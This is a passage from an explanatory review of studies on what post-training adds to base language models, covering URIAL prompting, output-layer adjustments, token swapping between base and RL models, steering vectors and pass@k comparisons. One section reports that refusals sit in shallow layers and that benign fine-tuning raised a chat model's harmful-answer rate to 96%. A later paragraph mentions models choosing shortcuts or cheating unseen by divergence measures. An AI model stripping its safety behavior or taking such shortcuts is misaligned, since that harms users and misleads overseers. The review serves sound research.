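Zhao and colleagues also changed the examples. When they matched each of the three answers with the wrong question, Llama 3.1 8B's first-question score dropped from 6.95 to 5.69, and it dropped to 3.73 when they used answers from unrelated kinds of task. Showing only the answers, without the questions, barely lowered the score, to 6.83. Apparently the examples help mostly by showing what a good answer looks like, but a style that doesn't suit the question lowers the score. Adding more examples helped at first but stopped helping after 10 to 30. Three extra examples, chosen because they raised the benchmark score, brought Llama 3.1 8B to 7.81, not far below the fine-tuned model's 8.27, though selecting them this way inflates the 7.81.

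The researchers then used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up. The remaining gap to the developers' own chat models therefore probably comes from the chat models' much larger training sets and from methods such as RLHF. This extra training could have added new abilities, or it could have brought out existing ones better than a prompt does. If a prompt brings out an ability, that is good evidence that the base model already had it, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence that the ability was missing.

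### Whether chat answers contain anything new

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared how base and chat models respond to questions with many reasonable answers. Researchers had already noticed that chat models give much the same reply each time, which could mean that post-training discards useful content. Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two replies by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If each reply has 60 distinct words and they share 30, the similarity is 30/90, or 0.33. On open-ended questions from the LIMA collection, the similarity between replies averaged 0.11 for Llama 2 7B and 0.34 for its chat version.

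Much of the lost variety either was poor content or reappeared within a single reply. The chat model's answers averaged 552 words, compared with 149 for the base model's, and one chat model answer often covered points spread across several base model answers. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, whereas the chat model tended to present both. When a base model reply contained something the chat model had left out, GPT-4 usually rated that reply unhelpful.

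The team then asked whether a base model could produce the chat model's answers without further training. They tried URIAL's prompt, then replaced its examples with the chat model's answers to other questions, and finally added a short summary of the answer they wanted to imitate. For each question, they took whichever of five replies was most similar to the chat model's answer. With the best prompts, similarity reached 0.33 on the LIMA questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones. Pairs of answers from the chat model itself had average similarities of 0.34 and 0.36 on the same two sets. Lake and colleagues concluded that current alignment methods "capture but do not extend" the useful part of what a base model can do as an assistant.

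The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The best prompts contained a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to reproduce, so the experiment partly tested whether it could expand a summary. Comparing the closest of five replies with an average over pairs also favours the base model. Shared words are a poor measure of correctness, because a solution that ends in 26 can have nearly the same words as one that ends in 28. The researchers left out programming questions and tested models with only 7 billion parameters. For open-ended questions to small chat models, though, the first half of the study is good evidence that post-training mainly filters and combines what the base model already produces.

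### Changing only the output layer

In these experiments "superficial" has meant whatever a prompt can bring about or whatever looks like style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* instead defines it by the part of the network that has to change. A language model passes text through many layers, in which it combines information from different tokens, and ends up with a list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. An output layer, the matrix W, then turns h into a score for every possible next token:

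scores = W × h

The researchers froze the earlier layers of a base model and added a trainable matrix, ΔW, to the output layer, so that the token scores became (W + ΔW) × h. They trained ΔW to reduce the KL divergence between the chat model's token distribution and the adjusted base model's, given the same text. Because ΔW can change which token the model produces from h but not how it computes h, they counted whatever the adjustment recovered as superficial knowledge and the rest as deeper.

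They applied this to Llama 2 at two sizes and included URIAL and training on LIMA's examples for comparison. All figures are percentages:

| Test and model size | Base | LIMA examples | URIAL | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics correct, 7B | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics correct, 13B | 6.6 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
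| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34 | 42 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 71 |
| Harmful answers, 7B | 66 | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers, 13B | 80 | 82 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The new output layer matched the chat model completely on harmful requests. In mathematics it recovered 58% of the improvement on average. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the new output layer removed nearly all of the differences. Later differences were smaller but harder to remove. Lin and colleagues had also found that the differences shrink over the course of an answer, but those that remain towards the end may be less superficial than their size suggests.

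One of the mathematics problems is similar to the baker's exercise. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but then added 204, 160 and 330 incorrectly and got $894. The chat model used the same method and got the right total, $694.

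When the researchers gave the base model the chat model's solution up to that total, the base model's first choice for the total's opening digit was still 8. They listed 15 places in the solution where the two models' first choices differed. Most involved wording or layout, such as "To" in place of a heading mark, but this digit decided whether the answer was right. They took the error as a sign that arithmetic of this kind needs changes in the deeper layers. One sum is weak evidence for that, though the scores in the table also support it.

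The example also makes it harder to separate style from ability. An opening such as "To find", which looks purely stylistic, led the model into a step-by-step solution with three correct products. A stylistic change can improve reasoning if it gets the model to write out steps it can already carry out.

An output layer is also large, with about 131 million numbers in Llama 2 7B (32,000 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns). The researchers trained theirs on questions from the same collections they used for testing. "Superficial" in their sense therefore means close to the output, and the change may still take a lot of information or many examples to learn.

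### Refusals in the thin layer

Refusal words are among the tokens that shift most often, and changing the output layer was enough to stop harmful answers, so safe behavior may depend largely on the shallow changes made in post-training. URIAL's results also support this. Llama 2 70B's safety grade rose from 1.50 with the bare template to 4.88 with URIAL's instructions and a single example, about renewable energy, that contains no refusal. The model could therefore already refuse, and a page of instructions was enough to make it do so more often.

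A shallow change can still rely on much that the model learned earlier. The new output layer stopped harmful answers but still let the model solve mathematics problems, so the frozen layers must already have represented some difference between the two kinds of request. Post-training only had to connect that difference to words such as "cannot". On this reading, pretraining supplies both the ability to recognize a harmful request and the language for declining it, while the tendency to decline comes mostly from later training.

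That disposition was easy to remove and almost as easy to restore. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on examples that were not themselves harmful raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. Adding a version of the paper's adjustment that works on the scores of the top-ranked tokens lowered the rate to 8%, with a loss of only one percentage point on a test of general knowledge. URIAL's prompt, which had worked well on the base models, lowered the rate only to 93%.

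## The same token comparison on reasoning models

When Lin and colleagues compared base models with chat models, most of the tokens that shifted were greetings, caveats and refusals. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran a similar comparison on models trained with outcome-based RL to solve mathematics problems. They too found almost no change at most positions. They also found that swapping a few dozen to a few hundred tokens per answer between the two models was enough to produce or erase the whole gain in accuracy.

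### Measuring the change at each position

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with two existing reasoning models trained from it by outcome-based RL and named after their training recipes, DAPO and SimpleRL. Such RL algorithms usually stop pushing a token's probability up once an update has multiplied it by about 1.2. DAPO raises that limit to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update. It also has no KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, whereas SimpleRL keeps the model closer to its starting point. On the 2024 AIME, the base model got 8.2% of answers right, SimpleRL 25.5% and DAPO 44.8%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

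As in the URIAL study, the trained model writes an answer and both models predict each token from the same preceding text. But Meng and colleagues compared the two token distributions themselves, where Lin and colleagues had relied mainly on ranks. Their measure, Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

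JS divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when they have no token in common. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. In the earlier example, "So" fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and "Wait" rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The average distribution is then 0.7 and 0.3, and the JS divergence is 0.10 nats. The team treated positions above 0.1 as highly divergent, so this example is almost exactly at the threshold.

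When generating text, the program kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the distribution, and the team calculated divergence on these truncated distributions. This makes changes look sparser than they are. For example, if a token's probability rises from 75% to 99%, it is the only token kept both times, so the measured change is zero. The team repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and found much the same pattern.

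On the 2024 AIME, divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Changes were also sparse in models based on Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-8B, and on a set of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen3-8B model had trained for nearly twice as many steps as a 7-billion-parameter model in the same study, so longer training doesn't necessarily remove the pattern.

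### Which tokens change

On average, the changes were largest at the start of an answer, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end. Meng and colleagues attribute the early changes to broad decisions about how to approach the problem, and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual answers varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout.

Numbers and mathematical operators mostly stayed the same. The tokens that changed included ordinary function words, words used in reasoning and pieces of equations. But a token's identity alone is weak evidence of whether the two models diverge. "The" was one of the most common tokens at highly divergent positions, yet the models nearly agreed at most positions where it occurred.

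Even where the distributions had changed a lot, the RL model's top token was seldom unlikely under the base model. At about 30% of these positions, both models had the same top token and differed only in the probabilities they gave the alternatives. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Under URIAL's classification, at most about 3% of all DAPO's positions would therefore count as shifted, compared with 5 to 8% for the chat models.

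A few promotions were much larger. At about 5% of DAPO's highly divergent positions, the base model had given the new first choice a probability below 1%. SimpleRL had almost no such cases. Meng and colleagues think these rare changes may still matter, because DAPO, the stronger model, has more of them. DAPO also changed some choices the base model had been confident about, while SimpleRL mostly changed choices the base model had been uncertain about.

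The comparison so far has the same weakness as URIAL's. The base model may predict the same tokens as the RL model only because the RL model's text already contains the plan. The swapping experiment avoids much of this problem because the base model writes most of the answer.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Suppose the base model is working on the baker's exercise and has written "The baker starts with". Both models predict the next token. If their distributions are similar, the program samples from the base model's. If the JS divergence between them is above a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 depending on the experiment, it samples from the RL model's instead. The base model might have given the highest probability to "12" and the RL model to "4". After "4", the base model continues with "trays of 12 rolls", and the solution proceeds differently than it would have after "12".

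The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, with the RL model writing the answer and the program drawing a token from the base model wherever the two diverged. In both directions, they varied the number of swaps allowed before the main model had to finish alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to close the gap, not counting draws that left the token unchanged.

| Test and RL model | Base model's accuracy, before and after | RL tokens inserted per answer | RL model's accuracy, before and after | Base tokens restored per answer |
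|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% → over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% → over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% → over 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% → under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5.0% → over 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32.0% → under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

Accuracy rose steadily as the program inserted more RL tokens, starting with the first few. The gain seems to come from many decisions spread over the answer. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 SimpleRL tokens scored slightly higher than SimpleRL itself, but the difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam.

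In the reverse experiment, most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable. Meng and colleagues note that a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, yet the answers went wrong. Some of the damage may come from the mixing itself, since the RL model has to continue from text it wouldn't have written. In two of the four experiments, accuracy ended slightly below the base model's own, and removing the effect of RL wouldn't explain that. Interference between the two models is a less likely explanation for the forward experiment, because it would not normally triple the number of correct answers.

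*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* describes a similar result for a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. About 8% of the words accounted for most of the gap between the two models. These words tended to come very early, where the model was deciding how to approach the problem and was most uncertain about what to write.

The swaps do not show that the base model could have found the right tokens itself. The RL model was run at every position, and its predictions determined both where to intervene and what to insert. Similarly, a chess grandmaster could win a game for a club player by changing one move in twenty. The player must already be able to carry on from a good position, but still can't tell which moves needed changing. If RL taught the model that judgement, the model learned a considerable skill, even though it changes few tokens.

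Meng and colleagues also tried to use the finding to improve training. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when they gave more weight to tokens whose probabilities were already changing a lot, and to 44.9% when they gave more weight to the tokens that were changing least. These results hardly favour one kind of token over the other, although Meng and colleagues took the first as support for the idea that a few tokens drive the improvement.

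### A sparse change can be a large one

It's tempting to conclude that a model that differs from its base at only 4% of positions has barely changed. Take the 38 tokens that brought the base model up to SimpleRL's accuracy, and suppose RL had raised the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.9. The base model would make all 38 choices with a probability of 0.2^38, or about 3 × 10^−27. The RL model would make them with a probability of 0.9^38, or about 1.8%. The ratio is

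(0.9 / 0.2)^38 = 4.5^38 ≈ 10^25

The probability of that exact path has risen from practically zero to about 1 in 55, even though every token on it was plausible from the start and the other 96% of the answer hasn't changed. If each choice is between two options, the KL divergences at the 38 positions sum to about 44 nats, compared with 0.51 for the single choice between "So" and "Wait".

But a correct solution rarely depends on one exact path. The model can write "so" or "therefore", define its variables in either order, or use another method, and all of these paths count as the same behaviour. The base model's chance of solving a problem is the sum of their probabilities. This chance averaged 8% on the 2024 AIME, so SimpleRL made a correct answer about three times as likely, not 10^25 times.

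A different calculation fits the same result. Suppose each of the 38 choices has several acceptable tokens, the choices are independent, and a single bad one makes the answer wrong. An accuracy of 8% then means that the base model picks an acceptable token 93.6% of the time. Reaching 25% requires 96.4%. On this account, RL made the model slightly more likely to pick an acceptable token at each choice.

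Both calculations are simplifications, and they differ in how many good alternatives they assume each choice has. We can't infer this from the number of changed tokens. The 8% average isn't enough either, because the base model may solve some problems often and others almost never. To find out whether a behaviour was rare, researchers have to sample the base model many times and count how often the behaviour appears in any form.

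Small changes at the remaining positions can also add up. Meng and colleagues prove that if a program swaps tokens wherever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold, the total divergence between the mixed model and the RL model is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.03 and 950 unswapped positions, this bound is 28.5 nats, which is still large. Accuracy recovered without these small changes, which is better evidence that they matter little for mathematics.

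### Imitation changes more than reward does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces denser changes. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This model differed from its base at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and the differences were spread throughout the answer. It also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three. In a related comparison, SFT changed the weights more as well.

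Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions by RL and by SFT. RL used only the correct answers as a guide, while SFT used solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the right answer. They trained one SFT model on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in its "thinking" mode, with a long chain of thought, and another on solutions it wrote without one. The figures below are percentages.

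| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| Following instructions (one of those four) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

The RL model improved most at mathematics and kept its other abilities, while both SFT models got much worse at everyday tasks. Some of the SFT models' scores on those tasks were below 4%, which may reflect answers in the wrong form more than lost knowledge. The RL model also stayed closer to the base model. On mathematics problems, its KL divergence from the base model was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for the SFT model trained without thinking. On prompts that test instruction following, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

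Two examples show which kinds of words shifted. On a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects called treeks, squigs and goolees, only 15 tokens in the RL model's answer changed rank compared with the base model, among them "Now", "define" and "add". In the SFT model's answer, 390 did. On a prompt asking for a resignation email to a boss, the counts were 14 for the RL model and 158 for the SFT model. The SFT model's shifted tokens included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which such an email has little need for. These counts are totals, so longer answers can have more shifted tokens.

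Much of the contrast arises because RL, unlike SFT, learns only from text the model has written. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will rarely turn up in 16 rollouts. So we would expect RL to mostly promote plausible candidates, and this alone doesn't prove that it can't go further. If each round of training multiplied a token's probability by 1.28, a token that started at 1% could pass 90% after 19 rounds.

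### Steering a base model through its reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also tried to get a base model to reason like a trained one, but they changed its internal computations instead of its text. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a particular behaviour.

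The researchers collected reasoning models' solutions to questions from many subjects and grouped the sentences by the activations behind them. Each group roughly matches a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result, going back to try another approach or setting a smaller goal. For each group, they searched for a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the sentences the reasoning model had written. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. At certain points where their predictions differed, the program used the reasoning model's activations to choose the next kind of step and added the matching vector. The base model's weights did not change.

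The team measured how much of the gap between the two models the steered base model closed:

gap closed = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

They tested four reasoning models of different sizes from a project called Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), which applies RL directly to base models. They also tested four that had learned by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and one, QwQ-32B, that had gone through SFT and then RL. These are some of the results, with accuracies in the order base, steered and reasoning model:

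| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Gap closed | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 51.9 → 68.1 → 74.7 | 71% | 39.1 → 55.2 → 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 71.5 → 90.7 → 93.4 | 88% | 63.9 → 75.7 → 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 94% | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 32% | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 | 15% |
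| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 29% | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 | 14% |

Across all the tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the RL models and about 8% for those trained only by SFT. For the RL models, the program steered only 5 to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas SFT on another model's solutions also changes the reasoning itself. This conflicts with Muennighoff and colleagues' suggestion that a small set of worked solutions merely activates an existing ability. But Venhoff and colleagues concede that their steering vectors may have fit the SFT models poorly.

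Checks on two of the RL models support the claim that timing and type of step matter. The full method closed about 77% of the gap, while adding the vector for a randomly chosen kind of step closed only 20 to 28%. Random vectors of the same size made the models worse than they were without steering. Steering at random positions made the smaller model slightly worse but closed 28% of the gap for the larger one.

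For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, steering also fell short of the 76% average on harder problems. It closed most of the gap on GSM8K's school word problems but only half to 60% on MATH500's harder ones. The 32-billion-parameter model with steering was still 14 percentage points behind the trained one. The method may be imprecise, or RL may have taught the model something that a handful of vectors can't reproduce. The results also depend on the details of the method. In an early version of the study, steering closed 56% of the gap on GSM8K for a Llama model trained on R1's solutions, but in the revised version it made the same base model slightly worse.

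Another steering study, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), had less success with the base model. It tested vectors for backtracking, the habit of abandoning a line of reasoning to try another. A vector the researchers calculated from the base model's own activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but had no such effect on the base model. They suspect that the vector represents a more abstract concept, which both models have but only the reasoning model uses to start backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues had trained their vectors specifically to change what the base model writes, which may be why theirs worked on it. But training a vector also adds information that the base model didn't have before, so success with one doesn't prove that the model could already reason that way unaided.

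### Style, correctness and values

URIAL's basic finding carries over to reasoning models. The trained model and its base agree at most positions, and where they differ, the trained model usually picks a token the base model already ranked highly. But the interpretation that the changed tokens are a matter of style doesn't carry over. If you removed "Thank you for asking" from Llama 2 Chat's answer about dogs, the answer would still be right. When Meng and colleagues put back 29 of the base model's tokens in SimpleRL's answers, SimpleRL lost two thirds of its correct answers.

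Huan and colleagues found that RL raised the rank of some words that look stylistic, such as the connecting words "But" and "So", which have no mathematical content. "But" might just introduce a caveat in a chat reply, while in the middle of a solution it can start a check that catches an error. These results fit fairly well with the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that post-training selects among things a base model could already write, but not with its claim that post-training selects formats.

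None of these studies measures values or dispositions. Nearly all the questions were mathematics problems or other tests with a correct answer. The low KL divergence that Huan and colleagues found on instruction-following prompts suggests that RL on mathematics leaves much of a model's other behaviour unchanged. But an average over ordinary prompts can miss a change that appears only in unusual situations, such as when a model has a chance to cheat.

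Like KL divergence, JS divergence can miss a change that matters for safety. In the earlier example, where a harmful reply becomes ten times as common, it is about 0.002 nats, a fiftieth of what Meng and colleagues counted as highly divergent. With the distribution cut off at 70%, both models would normally drop the token, and the change wouldn't affect the measurement at all. The swapping experiments also show that a few ordinary-looking tokens can determine how a long answer ends. If the same is true when a model chooses between an honest solution and a shortcut, the model could stay close to its base at 98% of positions and still choose the shortcut far more often.

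## Whether base models can already solve what reasoning models solve

The token-swapping experiments did not show whether a base model could make the key choices in a solution by itself. To test this, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem on its own. If it eventually solves everything the reasoning model solves, RL has mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

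### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

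C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to the baker's exercise are right. Then pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%. There are 120 ways to choose two of the 16 answers, and 66 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 45%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. Putting 4/16 into the first formula instead gives 43.75%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

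A benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. An RL model has a 50% chance on 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. Their scores would be:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

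The curves cross near k = 160, so which model looks more capable depends on how many attempts they get. RL has made the model far more reliable on most problems but has removed its small chance of solving the others.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which won a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

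The mathematics experiments compared RL models trained by other teams, including SimpleRL and DAPO, with the base models they were trained from. These were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's school word problems to the AIME. For programming and for mathematics with pictures, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, because open projects rarely apply RL directly to a base model in those areas. Models had up to 128 attempts at each problem on most of the large mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on small, hard ones such as the AIME. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples.

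The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, even an RL model that started almost 30 points ahead fell behind its base model with enough attempts.

The RL models and the models they were trained from mostly solved the same problems. One RL model based on Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Of about 50 programming problems, both models solved 19, the starting model alone solved four, and the RL model alone solved one.

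Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores on 821 similar problems that it had not trained on:

| RL steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at 256 attempts is small compared with the gain at one attempt, and it did not occur in every run. Models trained with three of the six RL algorithms the team tried scored higher than the base model at k = 256 on these problems, and all six did on MATH500. The differences were about a point or less. In this experiment, RL left the number of solvable problems roughly unchanged at first and reduced it as training went on.

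Unlike the RL-trained models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its base model along the whole curve after supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can reach, but not what a model can learn by imitation. Their explanation is that RL trains a model only on its own rollouts, while R1's solutions can contain steps the smaller model would almost never have written.

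### Lucky guesses

Some of the base models' lead at large k could be luck, because a model given enough attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly hit it within 8,192. Language models don't guess this blindly, but a base model's answers are usually more varied than an RL model's, which gives it more chances to be right by accident. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers per problem from several pairs of models and found that the answers were more concentrated after RL in every pair.

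To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the RL model each solved 25 such problems. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RL model's. On the AIME, the team first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. Of the rarely solved problems that remained, the base model had sound solutions to five of seven, with one unsound and one unclear, and the RL model had sound solutions to four of six.

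Judging whether a solution is sound is harder than it seems. Yue and colleagues print the base model's answer to an AIME problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents as an example of a correct solution. The model first gets a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible, and reaches the right answer, 73, on its third try. But along the way it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The final method is right, so the model didn't guess blindly, but it got the right answer only because the two errors cancel out, and it would have missed it if it had made just one of them.

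Programming tests are less vulnerable to guessing, since a wrong program seldom passes every check. The curves were much the same on these tests, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Problems gained and lost

Two models can have the same score but solve different problems, so Wu and colleagues compared results problem by problem. They usually allowed 1,024 to 8,192 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. The questions covered mathematics, science, programming, logic and general facts. They tested OLMo 2 only on mathematics, with 256 attempts at each problem.

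| RL model | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

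In every pair, RL lost more problems than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem about once in 8,192 attempts may well fail in the next 8,192. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain why the losses were consistently larger.

None of these starting models was strictly a base model. ProRL, Skywork and AceReason started from small models that had already learned to reason from R1's solutions. The table therefore shows what RL added to models that were already post-trained, not what it adds to a base model.

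Wu and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers doesn't have to lower pass@k, because an ideal update, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, never does. But actual training reinforces only the correct solutions that happen to appear among a few rollouts, and an update made for one problem also changes what the model does on others. Either could make the model stop producing a rare correct solution.

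Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at the variety of solutions more directly. They sampled 256 solutions per problem and grouped those with similar wording. On the 2024 AIME, these are the average numbers of distinct solutions per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
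| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| SFT on a reasoning model's solutions | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 |

RL alone removed about half of the wrong approaches and a quarter of the right ones. After SFT, RL removed most of the wrong approaches without reducing the variety of right ones, except on the 2025 AIME, where it also halved the right ones. How solutions are grouped depends on their wording, so two versions of the same argument can count as different approaches.

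Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems, once with RL and once with SFT. On Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0%. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 55.2%, fewer than the SFT model (66.9%) and the base model (63.2%).

### Longer and broader training

The strongest claims for new abilities come from work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Its developers at NVIDIA argue that additional RL steps can expand what a model can solve. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model so that training could continue without the model's answers becoming too uniform. They think RL adds little in subjects that pretraining covered well, such as mathematics, and more elsewhere.

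Wu and colleagues tested this with Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles that ProRL had used in training. They concentrated on puzzles that ProRL's developers had singled out as hard for the starting model. The test was not fully independent, because four of ProRL's eight authors took part in it, though that hardly suggests a bias against ProRL. These results cover the main patterns:

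| Puzzle | One attempt: before / after RL | Many attempts: before / after RL | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% / 88% | 90% / 100% | 4,096 |
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 100% / 100% | 8,192 |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2% / 10% | 35% / 49% | 16,384 |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 100% / 88% | 1,024 |
| Counting legs | 4% / 28% | 40% / 30% | 1,024 |

On the dice problems, the starting model solved none within four attempts per problem but all of them within 8,192. A researcher who stopped at four would have concluded that RL had created a new ability. Boxnet is better evidence for ProRL because the ProRL model kept its lead through 16,384 attempts. On family relationships and leg counting, the starting model ended up ahead of the ProRL model.

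Answer formats complicated the comparison. In one puzzle, the model has to write a palindrome. The starting model often put spaces between the letters, which the checker did not accept. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up such answers before scoring them. Without these changes, a model that had learned only the expected format would have seemed to gain a new ability.

On the other tests, counted in the earlier table, version 2 of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed at every attempt. 39 of these were outside mathematics, which fits the developers' view of where RL adds most. But version 2 also failed to solve 113 questions outside mathematics that the starting model had solved.

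NVIDIA has since introduced BroRL, which increases the number of rollouts per problem to get past the plateaus seen in longer training. A larger group of rollouts is more likely to contain at least one success on a hard problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 rollouts will include a success 15% of the time, and 512 rollouts will more than 99% of the time. More rollouts can therefore help the model learn from solutions it could already produce, but only rarely.

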